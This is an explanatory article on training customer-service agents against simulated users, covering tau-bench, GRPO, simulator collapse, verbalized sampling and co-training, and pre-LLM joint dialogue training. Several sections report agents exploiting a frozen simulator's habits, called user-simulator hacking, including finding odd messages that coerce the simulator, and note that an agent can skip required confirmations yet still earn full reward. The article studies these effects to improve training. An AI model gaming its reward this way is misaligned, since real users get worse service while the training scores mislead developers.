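# Adversarial and co-evolving user simulators for agent reinforcement learning

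## How is an agent trained against a simulated user?

A user simulator, or simulated user, is a program that plays the user in conversations with an agent. The agent is the model being trained, usually a large language model that talks to people and uses software tools on their behalf, for instance to change a flight or return a parcel. Early simulators used hand-written rules or simple statistics. Today the simulator is usually a second language model, prompted with a description of who the user is and what the user wants. Developers use simulators because an agent that learns by trial and error needs a great many conversations, and finding human partners for all of them is slow and expensive.

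Most developers leave the simulator unchanged while the agent learns. The agent can then overfit to the habits of one simulated user. *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin et al., 2026) calls this failure simulator collapse. Researchers therefore increasingly change the simulator too, making it harder to serve, more varied or more like a real person, often while the agent is still learning.

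### One conversation from start to finish

The standard setting is customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an airline customer, Mia Li. The simulator receives an instruction, hidden from the agent, that Mia wants her latest reservation to go to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, will accept a cancellation and a new booking if a change is impossible, and is concise. The agent starts with the airline's policy, under which customers cannot change a basic economy ticket and can cancel one only within 24 hours of booking.

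The simulated Mia asks for a different flight. The agent calls a tool that reads her reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, bought at 18:00 the day before. The current time in the policy document is 15:00, so 21 hours have passed. The agent explains that it cannot change the ticket but can cancel it and book another, and asks whether to go ahead. Mia agrees to the cancellation, and the agent calls a second tool, which records it in the airline's database. The episode ends when the simulator produces a stop marker. Yao and colleagues also limit the agent to 30 actions, counting messages and tool calls.

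A short program then sets the reward to 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent told the user everything the user had asked to know. Otherwise the reward is 0. In one retail task, the customer can return a water bottle or exchange some furniture, but not both, and wants to know how much each choice would save. The agent gets the reward only if the return is in the database and the figures 54.04 and 41.64 both appear in its messages. This method requires the hidden instruction to allow exactly one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and looked for ambiguities in the tasks that the agent almost always failed.

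The check is objective and easy to run, but it misses some problems. For example, an agent that processes a return without asking for confirmation breaks the policy but can still score 1. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 of these tasks and found that the 0-or-1 reward was largely unrelated to how good those people thought the service was.

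### The user as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning describes a problem as an agent acting in an environment. The environment has a state, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. In this setting the environment has two parts. The database half is ordinary code: the same tool call on the same records always gives the same result. The other half is the user. When the agent sends a message, the simulator reads the conversation so far and samples a reply, and that reply decides what the agent faces next. In symbols,

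xₜ₊₁ ~ u_φ( · | c, Hₜ, yₜ),

where c is the task with its hidden instruction, Hₜ the history up to turn t, yₜ the agent's message, xₜ₊₁ the user's reply, and φ the simulator's parameters.

Neither the agent nor the simulated user sees the whole state. The agent sees the policy, the messages, and its tool results, but has to infer the user's goal from what the user mentions. The simulated user sees its instruction and the messages, but not the tool calls. So the agent must ask good questions as well as make correct bookings, and how much information it gets from a question depends on the simulator.

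A new simulator is therefore a new environment, even with the same tasks, tools and reward. In the evaluation in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, GLM-4.5-Air completed 57.0% of retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking of the four agents tested changed much less than their scores. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that a language model told to act as a user gives predictable replies, close to a deterministic transition function, while real people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed.

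### Learning from groups of attempts

Training adjusts the agent's policy to maximize the average reward over the conversations that the agent and simulator produce together. The policy, written π_θ(y | H), is the probability that the agent, with parameters θ, produces message or tool call y after history H. This technical use of "policy" is unrelated to the airline's rules.

Much of the recent work uses an algorithm called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the agent, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. Each full attempt is a rollout, and rollout i receives the advantage

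Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the agent serves Mia four times. Her instruction stays the same, but the conversations differ because both models sample their words. One conversation leaves the database in the correct state and earns a reward of 1, while the other three earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful conversation gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training makes the agent's own words and tool calls in the successful conversation more likely, and those in the other three less likely. It treats the simulator's words only as observations.

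| Rewards of the four rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| all 1, or all 0 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The bottom row shows one reason the simulated user's difficulty matters. When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the agent learns nothing about the task from those conversations, as both *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) and *RePO* (2025) point out. This happens often once a task is easy. If an agent succeeds half the time, 87.5% of groups of four rollouts contain both successes and failures. If it succeeds 95% of the time, only about 19% do, and most of the computing time is wasted. If the user is impossible to satisfy, every rollout fails and all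 of the computing time is wasted.

GRPO also assigns credit coarsely, because every turn in a conversation gets the same advantage. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a turn that asks for a missing date gets the same score as a turn that repeats a failed search. A rollout may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the agent, such as when the simulator happened to give the date unprompted in that rollout but not in another. One remedy is to add rewards for individual turns, as *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) does for airline tasks.

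The full objective has two brakes on how far the agent can move:

average over the agent's tokens of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

A token is a word or piece of a word, and ρ is its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. Clipping removes any gain from moving ρ more than ε away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. The KL penalty also limits how far the policy moves. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy differs from a reference model, usually the agent as it was before reinforcement learning. If the two models give every continuation the same probability, the divergence is zero. If the reference model gives two possible words 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence at that point is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about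 0.37. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty; Shao and colleagues used 0.04. The reward alone doesn't measure whether the model still writes normal English, but the penalty helps preserve it by keeping the model close to the reference. Designers can apply the same penalty to a simulator, with a model of ordinary user speech as the reference.

### Tau-bench and tau2-bench

Mia's airline is from tau-bench, a benchmark made by Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The best agent in the original tests, GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks.

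In these tasks the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone-support domain in which the simulated user also has tools. The user can look at the status bar of a mock phone or switch off airplane mode, and the agent has to talk the user through the repair. A program combines small faults into 2,285 possible tasks, applies the known solution to each, and confirms that the phone then works. The benchmark uses 114 of these tasks. Some users have a persona, such as a 64-year-old retired librarian who is baffled by technical terms and gives information only when asked. Guiding the user is itself difficult. When the agent could operate the phone directly, GPT-4.1 did 18 percentage points better and o4-mini did 25 points better.

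Both benchmarks report reliability as well as average success. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test several answers and keep the one that works. A customer gets one conversation, so Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If c of n trials of a task succeeded, the estimates are

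pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Take five trials with three successes, and k = 2. There are ten pairs of trials. In three of them both trials succeeded, so pass^2 is 0.3. In only one did both fail, so pass@2 is 0.9. (Squaring the success rate of 0.6 would give 0.36, which is too high on average when trials are few.) A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. GPT-4o's 61% in retail fell below 25% when it had to succeed eight times out of eight.

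Simulated users also make mistakes. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed airline conversations for each of four ways of running the simulator, and attributed 2 to 4% of the failures to the simulated customer. Barres and colleagues had two annotators check every user turn. They found errors in 47% of airline conversations, and in 13% of conversations an error made the task impossible. The two counts are not directly comparable, since one covers only failed conversations and the simulators ran on different models. The second is probably the better guide, because its annotators were looking specifically for user errors. In the telephone domain, where the state of the mock phone limits what the user can do, the figures were lower, at 16% and 6%. In training, an error that makes the task impossible gives the agent a reward of zero that it could not have avoided.

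The strongest models now score near the maximum on parts of these benchmarks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a score of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the telephone domain. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that domain in its index with a harder banking one from Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which also corrected wrong answers in the older tasks. Training research mostly uses small models, which still have room to improve. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model in Bao and colleagues' experiments completed 46.7% of tau2-bench retail tasks. Small differences in score need caution, though, because three runs of one configuration in that study ended up to 6.1 points apart on another booking benchmark.

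### What to ask of a simulator

Researchers optimize simulated users for difficulty, variety or realism, and success at one does not bring the others.

A user is difficult if the agent fails more often with them or has to work harder to succeed. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim and colleagues (2026) simulated uncooperative users who still supply everything the agent needs, and strong agents did markedly worse with them. Variety means that the agent meets users who differ from one another, for example in how much they talk or whether they know their order number, so repeating a single difficult user provides no variety.

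A simulator is realistic if it resembles human users. Zhou and colleagues measure this in part by four kinds of behaviour: style of speech, how much the user reveals per turn, how the user asks for clarification, and how the user reacts to the agent's errors. The best of 31 simulators scored 76.0 on an index that combines these with task outcomes and satisfaction ratings, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. A typical fault is to volunteer too much information. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, give the example of a simulated patient who lists every relevant symptom almost unprompted. More realism can make a simulator harder or easier for the agent, depending on how it compared with real users to begin with. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that a fixed GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on tau-bench with 63.6% of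 real users, 82 to 84% of users played by leading commercial models, and under 50% of users played by raw pretrained models.

Methods also differ in whether and how they change the simulator. A frozen simulator stays the same throughout the agent's training, though it may be a purpose-built model. Phan and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on human conversations before freezing it. In a searched simulator, the model's weights also stay fixed, but a program tries different prompts, personas or rules of behaviour and keeps the ones that score well. Gradient training changes the weights, either by imitating human users or by reinforcement learning in which the simulator has its own reward. Co-training updates the simulator and the agent in the same process. Yu and colleagues co-train an agent with a population of simulators.

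Most of the reward designs for simulators are versions of one objective. For a conversation d on task c, choose the simulator that maximizes the average of

Diff(d) + λ · Real(d), subject to Valid(c, d).

Diff can be as simple as 1 minus the agent's reward. Real measures how human the user's side of the conversation looks, and λ sets its weight. Valid is the condition that the simulated user keeps its assigned goal, gives the needed information and behaves consistently. There is no term for variety because it can't be measured from one conversation. To get variety, designers have to score a set of users together or keep several simulators.

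In a made-up example, one version of Mia delivers a long complaint before each answer. The agent fails with her 80% of the time, and her realism score is 0.2. A second version leaves out her destination until the agent asks. The agent fails with her 50% of the time, and her realism score is 0.8. When λ is 0.25, the first version has the higher total, 0.85 to 0.70. When λ is 1, the second does, 1.3 to 1.0. A third version never identifies herself or her reservation, so the agent always fails. Even with a realism score of 0.1, she would have the highest total at the lower λ if the validity condition didn't rule her out.

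If λ is zero, the objective trains a purely adversarial simulator that stays within the rules. Without Diff, it trains the simulator only for realism, a target that doesn't change as the agent learns. Diff does change, because it depends on the agent as well as the user. For example, the agent may fail with the complaining Mia 80% of the time early in training and 10% of the time later, even if her weights and prompt stay the same.

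## Why train the simulated user as well as the agent?

An agent that trains with one frozen simulator learns to serve users, for example by asking which reservation Mia means. It also learns which wording gets that particular language model to give the reservation number. Both skills raise the reward, but only the first helps the agent serve other users.

Yu and colleagues attribute simulator collapse to mode collapse in the user simulator, which keeps giving one dominant kind of reply where real users would reply in many ways. Most of the agent's reward therefore comes from conversations of that kind. The agent learns a narrow strategy that exploits them and does poorly with unseen simulators and real users.

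### Where the dominant mode comes from

Most simulators are instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests and be helpful. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reviews several studies in which such models kept reverting to the same assistant-like language. One study traced this to an "assistant axis" in the model's internal activations, which persisted even when the prompt assigned a persona.

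A longer list of personas may not produce more kinds of user. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) describes a trial in which simulated users of coding assistants behaved much alike, even though their personas were drawn at random from the coding-related part of a public collection.

The damage is worse when the simulator's dominant behaviour is also unlike a person's. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* describes an agent that tutors a simulated beginner in linear algebra. The beginner understands every explanation at once, so the tutor has no incentive to explain well. Likewise, if a simulated shopper accepts the first reasonable espresso machine, the agent has no incentive to find out what the shopper cares about. The essay also predicts that if some odd message can coerce a simulator into cooperating, an agent with enough training will find it.

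### What an agent learns from a predictable user

Suppose the agent can open the conversation with Mia with a broad request for all the details or by asking for one item at a time. The frozen simulator answers the broad request in full 95% of the time, and the task then succeeds. The other 5% of the time it replies vaguely, and an agent with no fallback fails. Other users, whether people or different simulators, answer the broad request in full only 40% of the time. Asking for one item at a time succeeds with 85% of users of every kind. A better agent would make the broad request first and switch to single questions if the reply was vague. The table gives the success rates that result from these invented numbers, with a more varied simulator added for comparison.

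| What the agent does | Frozen simulator (95% full answers) | Varied simulator (60%) | Other users (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad request only | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| One item at a time | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Broad request, then single items if the reply is vague | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Suppose the agent starts out using the two simple openings equally often. It succeeds 90% of the time in training and would succeed 62.5% of the time with other users. Training against the frozen simulator favours the broad request. As the agent shifts entirely to that opening, its success rate with other users falls to 40%, but a developer who watches only the training curve sees a steady rise to 95%.

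The strategy in the bottom row works best with every user, but the frozen simulator gives the agent little reason to learn it. The strategy adds about 4 points over the broad request alone in training and 51 points with other users. The agent also gets little practice at it, because with four rollouts per task, 81% of groups contain no vague reply. With the varied simulator, only 13% of groups lack one, and recovering from a vague reply adds 34 points.

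A KL penalty slows the agent's shift toward the broad request but doesn't stop it. If we treat the choice between the two openings as a single decision, the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the original odds of the broad request by exp(difference in reward / β), where β is the penalty's weight. Here the rewards differ by 0.10, so with β at 0.04 the factor is e^2.5, or about 12. An agent that began by choosing each opening half the time would end up making the broad request 92% of the time.

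Yu and colleagues formalize simulator collapse theoretically. The following calculation is a simplification and not their theorem, but it shows why the pull can be so strong. Let ε be the share of conversations in which the simulator departs from its dominant behaviour. The agent's average training reward is

J = (1 − ε) · R_dominant + ε · R_other.

Now take a change in the agent that gains g in the dominant conversations and loses ℓ in the others. It raises J whenever

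ℓ < g · (1 − ε) / ε.

When ε is 0.05, the factor (1 − ε)/ε is 19, so a gain of one point with the usual Mia outweighs any loss of less than 19 points with the unusual one. Among users who show the dominant behaviour only 40% of the time, the same change does net harm if the loss exceeds two-thirds of a point. When ε is zero, losses with other users don't affect the reward.

The calculation assumes a trade-off between performing well with the dominant user and performing well with the rest. If behavior that works with the simulator also works with every user, a narrow simulator does no harm. Experiments are needed to measure how often the trade-off occurs.

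### The temperature experiment

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) changed only how predictable the simulator was, by varying its sampling temperature T. A language model gives each possible next word i a score zᵢ and picks it with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ / T), so lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring word more likely. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1.0, they have probabilities of about 98% and 2% at temperature 0.1.

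Zeng and colleagues trained two agents, using DeepSeek-V3.2 to simulate the user at temperature 0.1 for one and 1.0 for the other. Both agents started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained on the same kind of synthetic task, which requires the agent to bring a database into a target state. During training, the researchers tested both agents on tau2-bench with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, and also with GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with.

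The agent trained with the predictable simulator earned reward faster and reached a higher level. Its test scores stayed high to the end when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. When GPT-4.1 did, its scores rose and then fell, with the retail score dropping sharply after a peak around step 600 to 700. Zeng and colleagues call this failure user-simulator hacking. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or kept improving, and eventually passed those of the other agent.

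The higher training reward is weak evidence of overfitting by itself, because a predictable user may be easier to serve. The score falling with one simulated customer while staying high with the other is much harder to explain without overfitting. However, this result comes from one agent model and one pair of simulators, and Zeng and colleagues show the gap as curves without reporting its size. Their standard training recipe also sets the KL penalty to zero, which removes one constraint on this kind of drift.

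The experiment also matters for their main result. Their best agent completed 79.5% of tau2-bench tasks, against 40.7% for the untrained model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. The training simulator ran at temperature 1.0, which should limit the effect of this overlap. Several rival systems in the comparison were tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer instead.

Agents do not always keep an advantage with the simulator they trained with. Bao and colleagues trained agents with either the 20-billion- or the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, as the user. After four passes through the training tasks, the agents did better with their own simulators, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, they did better with the other simulator. If the agents had been overfitting steadily to their own simulators, the advantage should have grown.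 Bao and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory, and it is weak evidence either way because of the noise between their training runs.

### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues tried one remedy that leaves the simulator's weights alone and one that trains them.

The former is verbalized sampling. Normally a simulator writes one reply, and if asked again it tends to write much the same reply in other words. In verbalized sampling it writes out a distribution of replies:

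1. The prompt asks the simulator for several different things the user might say next, each with a probability.
2. A program draws one of them according to those probabilities.
3. The agent receives only that reply, and the process starts again at the next turn.

If the agent asks Mia for all her details, the simulator might list a full answer at 50%, a bare "I just want to fly to San Francisco" at 30%, and a question about why the agent needs to know at 20%. Raising the temperature would instead make each word choice more random, which can change the phrasing without changing what Mia does. Listing replies this way requires extra text at every turn. The model also generates the probabilities itself, and they are not measured frequencies of human behaviour, so the method can add variety without adding realism.

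The other remedy is co-training with a population of simulators. One round of this kind of training runs roughly as follows:

1. The program picks a task and a simulator from the population.
2. The agent and that simulator hold a group of conversations.
3. The agent's rewards update the agent, as in ordinary training.
4. The simulator's rewards update the simulator in the same way, through the user's words.

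The agent may face a different simulator in the next round, and a simulator it meets again may have changed. The agent therefore gets little reward on average from a trick that works on only one of them.

Suppose four versions of Mia answer the broad request in full 95%, 70%, 40% and 15% of the time. The average is 55%, so asking for one item at a time, at 85%, is now the better of the two simple openings. This holds even if all four stay frozen. If further training rewards the simulators when the agent succeeds, it pushes them to answer the broad request in full more often, and all four may drift towards 95%. Rewarding them when the agent fails has the opposite effect, and they may end up telling the agent nothing.

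Yu and colleagues tested both remedies on three benchmarks: Persuasion for Good, in which one speaker tries to persuade another to donate to charity; tau2-bench; and CooperBench, which tests cooperation on programming tasks. Compared with reinforcement learning against a single simulator, verbalized sampling raised held-out success by up to 9% and co-training raised it by up to 14%. A study with real people found a similar gain. Training against a single simulator also made the agent's own behaviour less varied, and both remedies prevented that.

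Separate evidence for co-training comes from sales calls. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, also found that an agent trained against a fixed partner learned to exploit that partner's regularities. They trained both roles, with separate rewards, advantages and updates for each, then froze the agent and tested it with partners not used in training. When selling vehicles by telephone, the agent succeeded 89.6% of the time, against 84.6% for the best method that trained only one side, a reduction in failures of about a third.

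### Could a better frozen simulator do as much?

Much of this evidence also fits a simpler explanation: the agent needs varied users, whether or not they learn. Zeng and colleagues improved transfer by changing one sampling setting on a frozen model. Verbalized sampling also works with a frozen model, and if its 9% gain and the 14% gain from co-training came from the same benchmark, it would account for nearly two-thirds of the co-training gain.

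Better frozen simulators are also available. The method in *Mine, Sample, Render* compares real conversations to find the attributes on which users differ, then puts a sampled combination of those attributes in the simulator's prompt. On coding conversations, this made every simulator tested behave more like real users, with no retraining. However, the evaluation measured the simulators' resemblance to users, not the success of agents trained with them. Phan and colleagues did evaluate agents, and found that a frozen simulator trained on human conversations prepared them for unfamiliar simulators better than a frozen GPT-5.5 did. Suh and colleagues varied only the simulator and tested the resulting assistants with real people.

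A frozen simulator has practical advantages too. Developers can check it for errors once, and can compare two agents knowing that both trained in the same environment. Co-training updates more models, and each update can introduce new faults.

Training the simulated users along with the agent can address weaknesses that the designer didn't think to vary. A designer can vary how talkative the users are and how much they remember, but the agent may still find a message that works on every simulator, because they all come from similar instruction-tuned models. Unlike frozen simulators, simulators that train alongside the agent can adapt to that message, provided their reward encourages it.

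Variety also has to take a form that the agent can learn from. Bao and colleagues replaced 20% or 40% of the sentences in the simulated user's replies with a note that they were inaudible. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with the normal user completed 41.2% of tau2-bench retail tasks when tested with 40% of the sentences masked. An agent trained with 40% masking did no better on the same test, at 39.2%, and it completed 47.1% of tasks with the normal user, compared with 53.9% for the first agent. Mixing masking levels or raising the level gradually gave no gain beyond the noise.

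Changing the learning algorithm helped more. In Bao and colleagues' method, STAGPO, the agent writes down what the task requires, what is still missing and what it has tried, so that training can compare turns from different rollouts that reached the same situation. On ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, a 2-billion-parameter agent trained with the 40% user reached 76.8% with that user, compared with 72.0% under ordinary GRPO. Only the STAGPO agent had a short round of imitation training beforehand, so the algorithm may not account for the whole gain. Even so, when training with difficult users fails to help, the simulator may not be the cause.

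Four comparisons would show what co-training itself contributes. Each needs the same agent, tasks and number of conversations on both sides.

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| One frozen simulator, sampled narrowly or widely | Variety of replies |
| One frozen simulator or a frozen population | Variety of users |
| A frozen population or the same population with updates | Training the simulators |
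| Live co-training or a new agent trained with saved copies of the co-trained simulators | Adapting the simulators to the current agent |

The temperature experiment and the verbalized sampling result belong in the top row. The 14% for co-training combines the second and third rows, since it compares a learning population against a fixed single simulator. Wang and colleagues come closest to the third row, using one partner instead of a population. But a changing partner also shows the agent a series of different users, so their result doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of training the simulator.

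The experiment in the bottom row would distinguish between them. Developers would save copies of the simulators throughout co-training, freeze them all, and train a new agent on the mixture. If that agent did as well with unfamiliar users as the co-trained agent, co-training would be a way to produce a varied set of users, which developers could make once and reuse. If it did worse, the simulators would have to keep changing along with the agent. At least some of the users in the final test should be human, because an agent that exploits simulators' assistant-like habits could score well with an unfamiliar simulator that has the same habits and still fail with people.

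## What did joint training of dialogue systems and simulated users show before large language models?

English and Heeman trained both sides of a conversation in 2005, and were the first to do so according to *Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning* (Papangelis, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Researchers usually wanted to save labour, since a good simulated user is about as hard to build as the agent, and they hoped that the two could improve each other. They mostly rewarded the simulated user for helping the agent succeed, whereas an adversarial simulated user is rewarded for making the agent fail.

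### Hand-written and corpus-trained users

Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trace statistical simulators back to 1997. The earliest simulator predicted the user's next move from the agent's last one. Its moves were dialogue acts, coded messages such as request(phone) or inform(food=Italian). It had no goal, so its behaviour was incoherent over a whole conversation.

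*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) gave the simulated user a goal and an agenda. The goal lists what the user wants (a cheap Italian restaurant) and what the user needs to find out (its address). The agenda is a stack of things the user still has to say. If the agent offers a French restaurant, a rule can put a correction on top of the stack. An agent trained with this simulated user did well with human subjects. The method needs no recorded conversations, but someone has to write rules for every new task.

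Kreyssig and colleagues instead trained a neural network to write the user's sentences by imitating callers in 1,609 conversations with a restaurant information service. They trained five agents with this simulator and five with an agenda-based simulator, then tested every agent with both simulators.

| Agents trained with | Success with agenda-based user | Success with neural user |
|---|---|---|
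| Agenda-based user | 99.5% | 45.5% |
| Neural user | 94.0% | 96.6% |

Even training with the neural user led to some overfitting. Agents trained with it succeeded with 97.3% of agenda-based users after 1,000 training conversations, but with only 94.0% after 4,000. In 1,000 conversations with real people, two agents trained with the neural user succeeded 91.8% and 93.4% of the time, compared with 90.0% and 88.5% for two trained with the agenda-based user. This gap is much smaller than the one in the table, partly because Kreyssig and colleagues picked the best agents for this test.

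### Two recurrent networks, 2017

Liu and Lane (2017), in *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, trained both the dialogue system and the simulated user on DSTC2, a public restaurant dataset. Each was a recurrent neural network, which processes a conversation turn by turn and carries forward a numerical summary of it.

The agent's network received its own last message, the user's message and whether the database had a matching restaurant. It chose one of 52 actions, estimated the area, food and price range the user wanted, and pointed to a restaurant in the search results. The simulator's network received the user's goal and the latest messages, chose one of 100 actions and filled in details such as the type of food. Fixed templates turned both networks' choices into sentences.

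Training went as follows:

1. Each network learned separately to imitate its side of 1,612 recorded conversations.
2. The simulator received a random goal, and the two networks talked for up to 20 turns.
3. After each turn, a program scored how closely the agent's estimate of the goal matched the real one. The increase in the score since the previous turn was the reward.
4. One network learned from 100 conversations while the other stayed fixed, and then they swapped.

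The last step alternates between updating the two networks because, if both changed at once, each would be learning to work with an outdated version of the other.

Suppose the score is simply the share of the user's three preferences that the agent has right. The user wants a cheap Italian restaurant in the north. When the agent already knows about the Italian food and now learns that the restaurant should be cheap, the score rises from 1/3 to 2/3 and the reward is 1/3. The updates follow

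agent: average of R · ∇ log π_θ(agent's action)

user: average of R · ∇ log u_φ(user's action),

where R is the reward from that turn onward, with later rewards discounted. R is the same in both lines. So the simulator learns to do whatever helps the agent identify its goal.

| Training | Success with REINFORCE | Success with actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning for the agent only | 50.2% | 50.6% |
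| Reinforcement learning for both | 61.1% | 64.7% |

REINFORCE is the plain method above, and actor-critic adds a network that predicts the reward, to make the updates less noisy. Training the simulated user as well added 11 to 14 points. However, Liu and Lane tested each agent only with the simulator it had trained with, not with people or another simulator. The agent in the middle row faced the original simulator and the one in the bottom row faced the improved simulator, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from improving the agent. They kept the simulated user's choices random during the test, partly to stop the two sides from fully cooperating and exploiting the game. They also found that actor-critic training tended to concentrate the simulator's choices on fewer actions, which made it more likely to get stuck.

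### Learning through language, 2019

Papangelis and colleagues replaced the templates with neural networks that wrote each side's sentences, so either side could produce the wrong sentence or misinterpret the other's. In one conversation, the agent chose to give a phone number, but its sentence generator produced a postcode. The networks for understanding and writing sentences stayed fixed after supervised training, and only the choice of dialogue acts kept changing.

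The dialogue system and the simulated user learned at the same time, using an algorithm called WoLF-PHC. The algorithm compares the expected reward of a learner's current policy with that of the average of its past policies. It changes the current policy slowly when that policy is doing better than the average and quickly when it is doing worse, which helps the learner keep up with a partner that is also learning.

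Papangelis and colleagues rewarded both the agent and the simulated user for completing the task and deducted a little for every turn. The simulated user also lost reward for each question in its goal that it failed to ask, and the agent lost reward for each question it failed to answer. After 20,000 training conversations, the pair succeeded 66.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a pair trained only by imitation. The comparison didn't include an agent trained by reinforcement learning against a frozen user, so the 20-point difference combines the effects of reinforcement learning and joint training. The researchers left tests with people for later work.

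They also trained a pair that exchanged dialogue acts instead of sentences. Its agent succeeded with 95% of agenda-based users when both sides used acts. The success rate was only 52.6% when the pair had to use sentences.

Another experiment measured success separately for the agent and the user. If the user leaves out its price limit and the agent meets every preference it was given, only the agent succeeds. Training on these separate measures worked less well. The agent asked fewer questions, and the user didn't repeat its preferences after a wrong offer.

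### A separate reward for each role, 2020–2021

In *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition*, Takanobu, Liang and Huang (2020) kept a shared reward and added one for each role. They used MultiWOZ, a set of about 10,000 human conversations about hotels, trains, restaurants and other services, in which one user may need several bookings. The dialogue system and simulated user again exchanged dialogue acts.

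| Reward | Who receives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| User | Simulated user | −5 for an empty turn; −1 for asking a question before stating all preferences; +20 for expressing the whole goal, otherwise −5 |
| Agent | Agent | −5 for an empty turn; −1 for a late answer; +20 for doing what the user described, otherwise −5 |
| Shared | Both | −1 per turn; +5 for each completed part; +20 for meeting the user's actual goal, otherwise −5 |

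If the user wants a hotel with parking but never mentions the parking, an agent that books a hotel without it can still earn its own +20. Both sides get −5 from the shared reward, and the user gets another −5 for not expressing the goal, so most of the penalty goes to the side that made the mistake.

A separate value function predicts each of the three rewards. The user's value function sees only what the user knows, the agent's sees only what the agent knows, and the shared one sees both. Each gives an advantage,

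A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. The agent learns from A_agent + A_shared and the simulator from A_user + A_shared. The value functions are only for training, so in conversation neither side has access to the other's private information.

Takanobu and colleagues tested the trained pairs together on 1,000 goals, and then tested each side with a rule-based partner it had never met.

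| Training | Trained pair | Agent with rule-based user | User with rule-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.7% | 84.2% | 51.7% |
| Each side trained against a fixed partner | 58.7% | 84.3% | 77.2% |
| Alternating, as in Liu and Lane | 64.6% | 82.5% | 75.5% |
| Together, one value function | 66.6% | 86.4% | 74.7% |
| Together, three value functions | 70.1% | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The right-hand columns show that most of the improvement was in the user. With three value functions, the user gained 32 points with an unfamiliar agent, while the agent gained only 3.5 points with an unfamiliar user. Alternating training raised the pair's success by 15 points but made the agent slightly worse with the rule-based user. An agent from earlier work, trained directly with that user, reached 92.1%.

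Training one side at a time gave similar results. The pair's success rose from 49.7% to 60.2% when only the simulator learned, and to 51.1% when only the agent learned. Crowdworkers who read conversations two at a time usually judged the pair with three value functions more successful than the others, but they didn't talk to the agent themselves.

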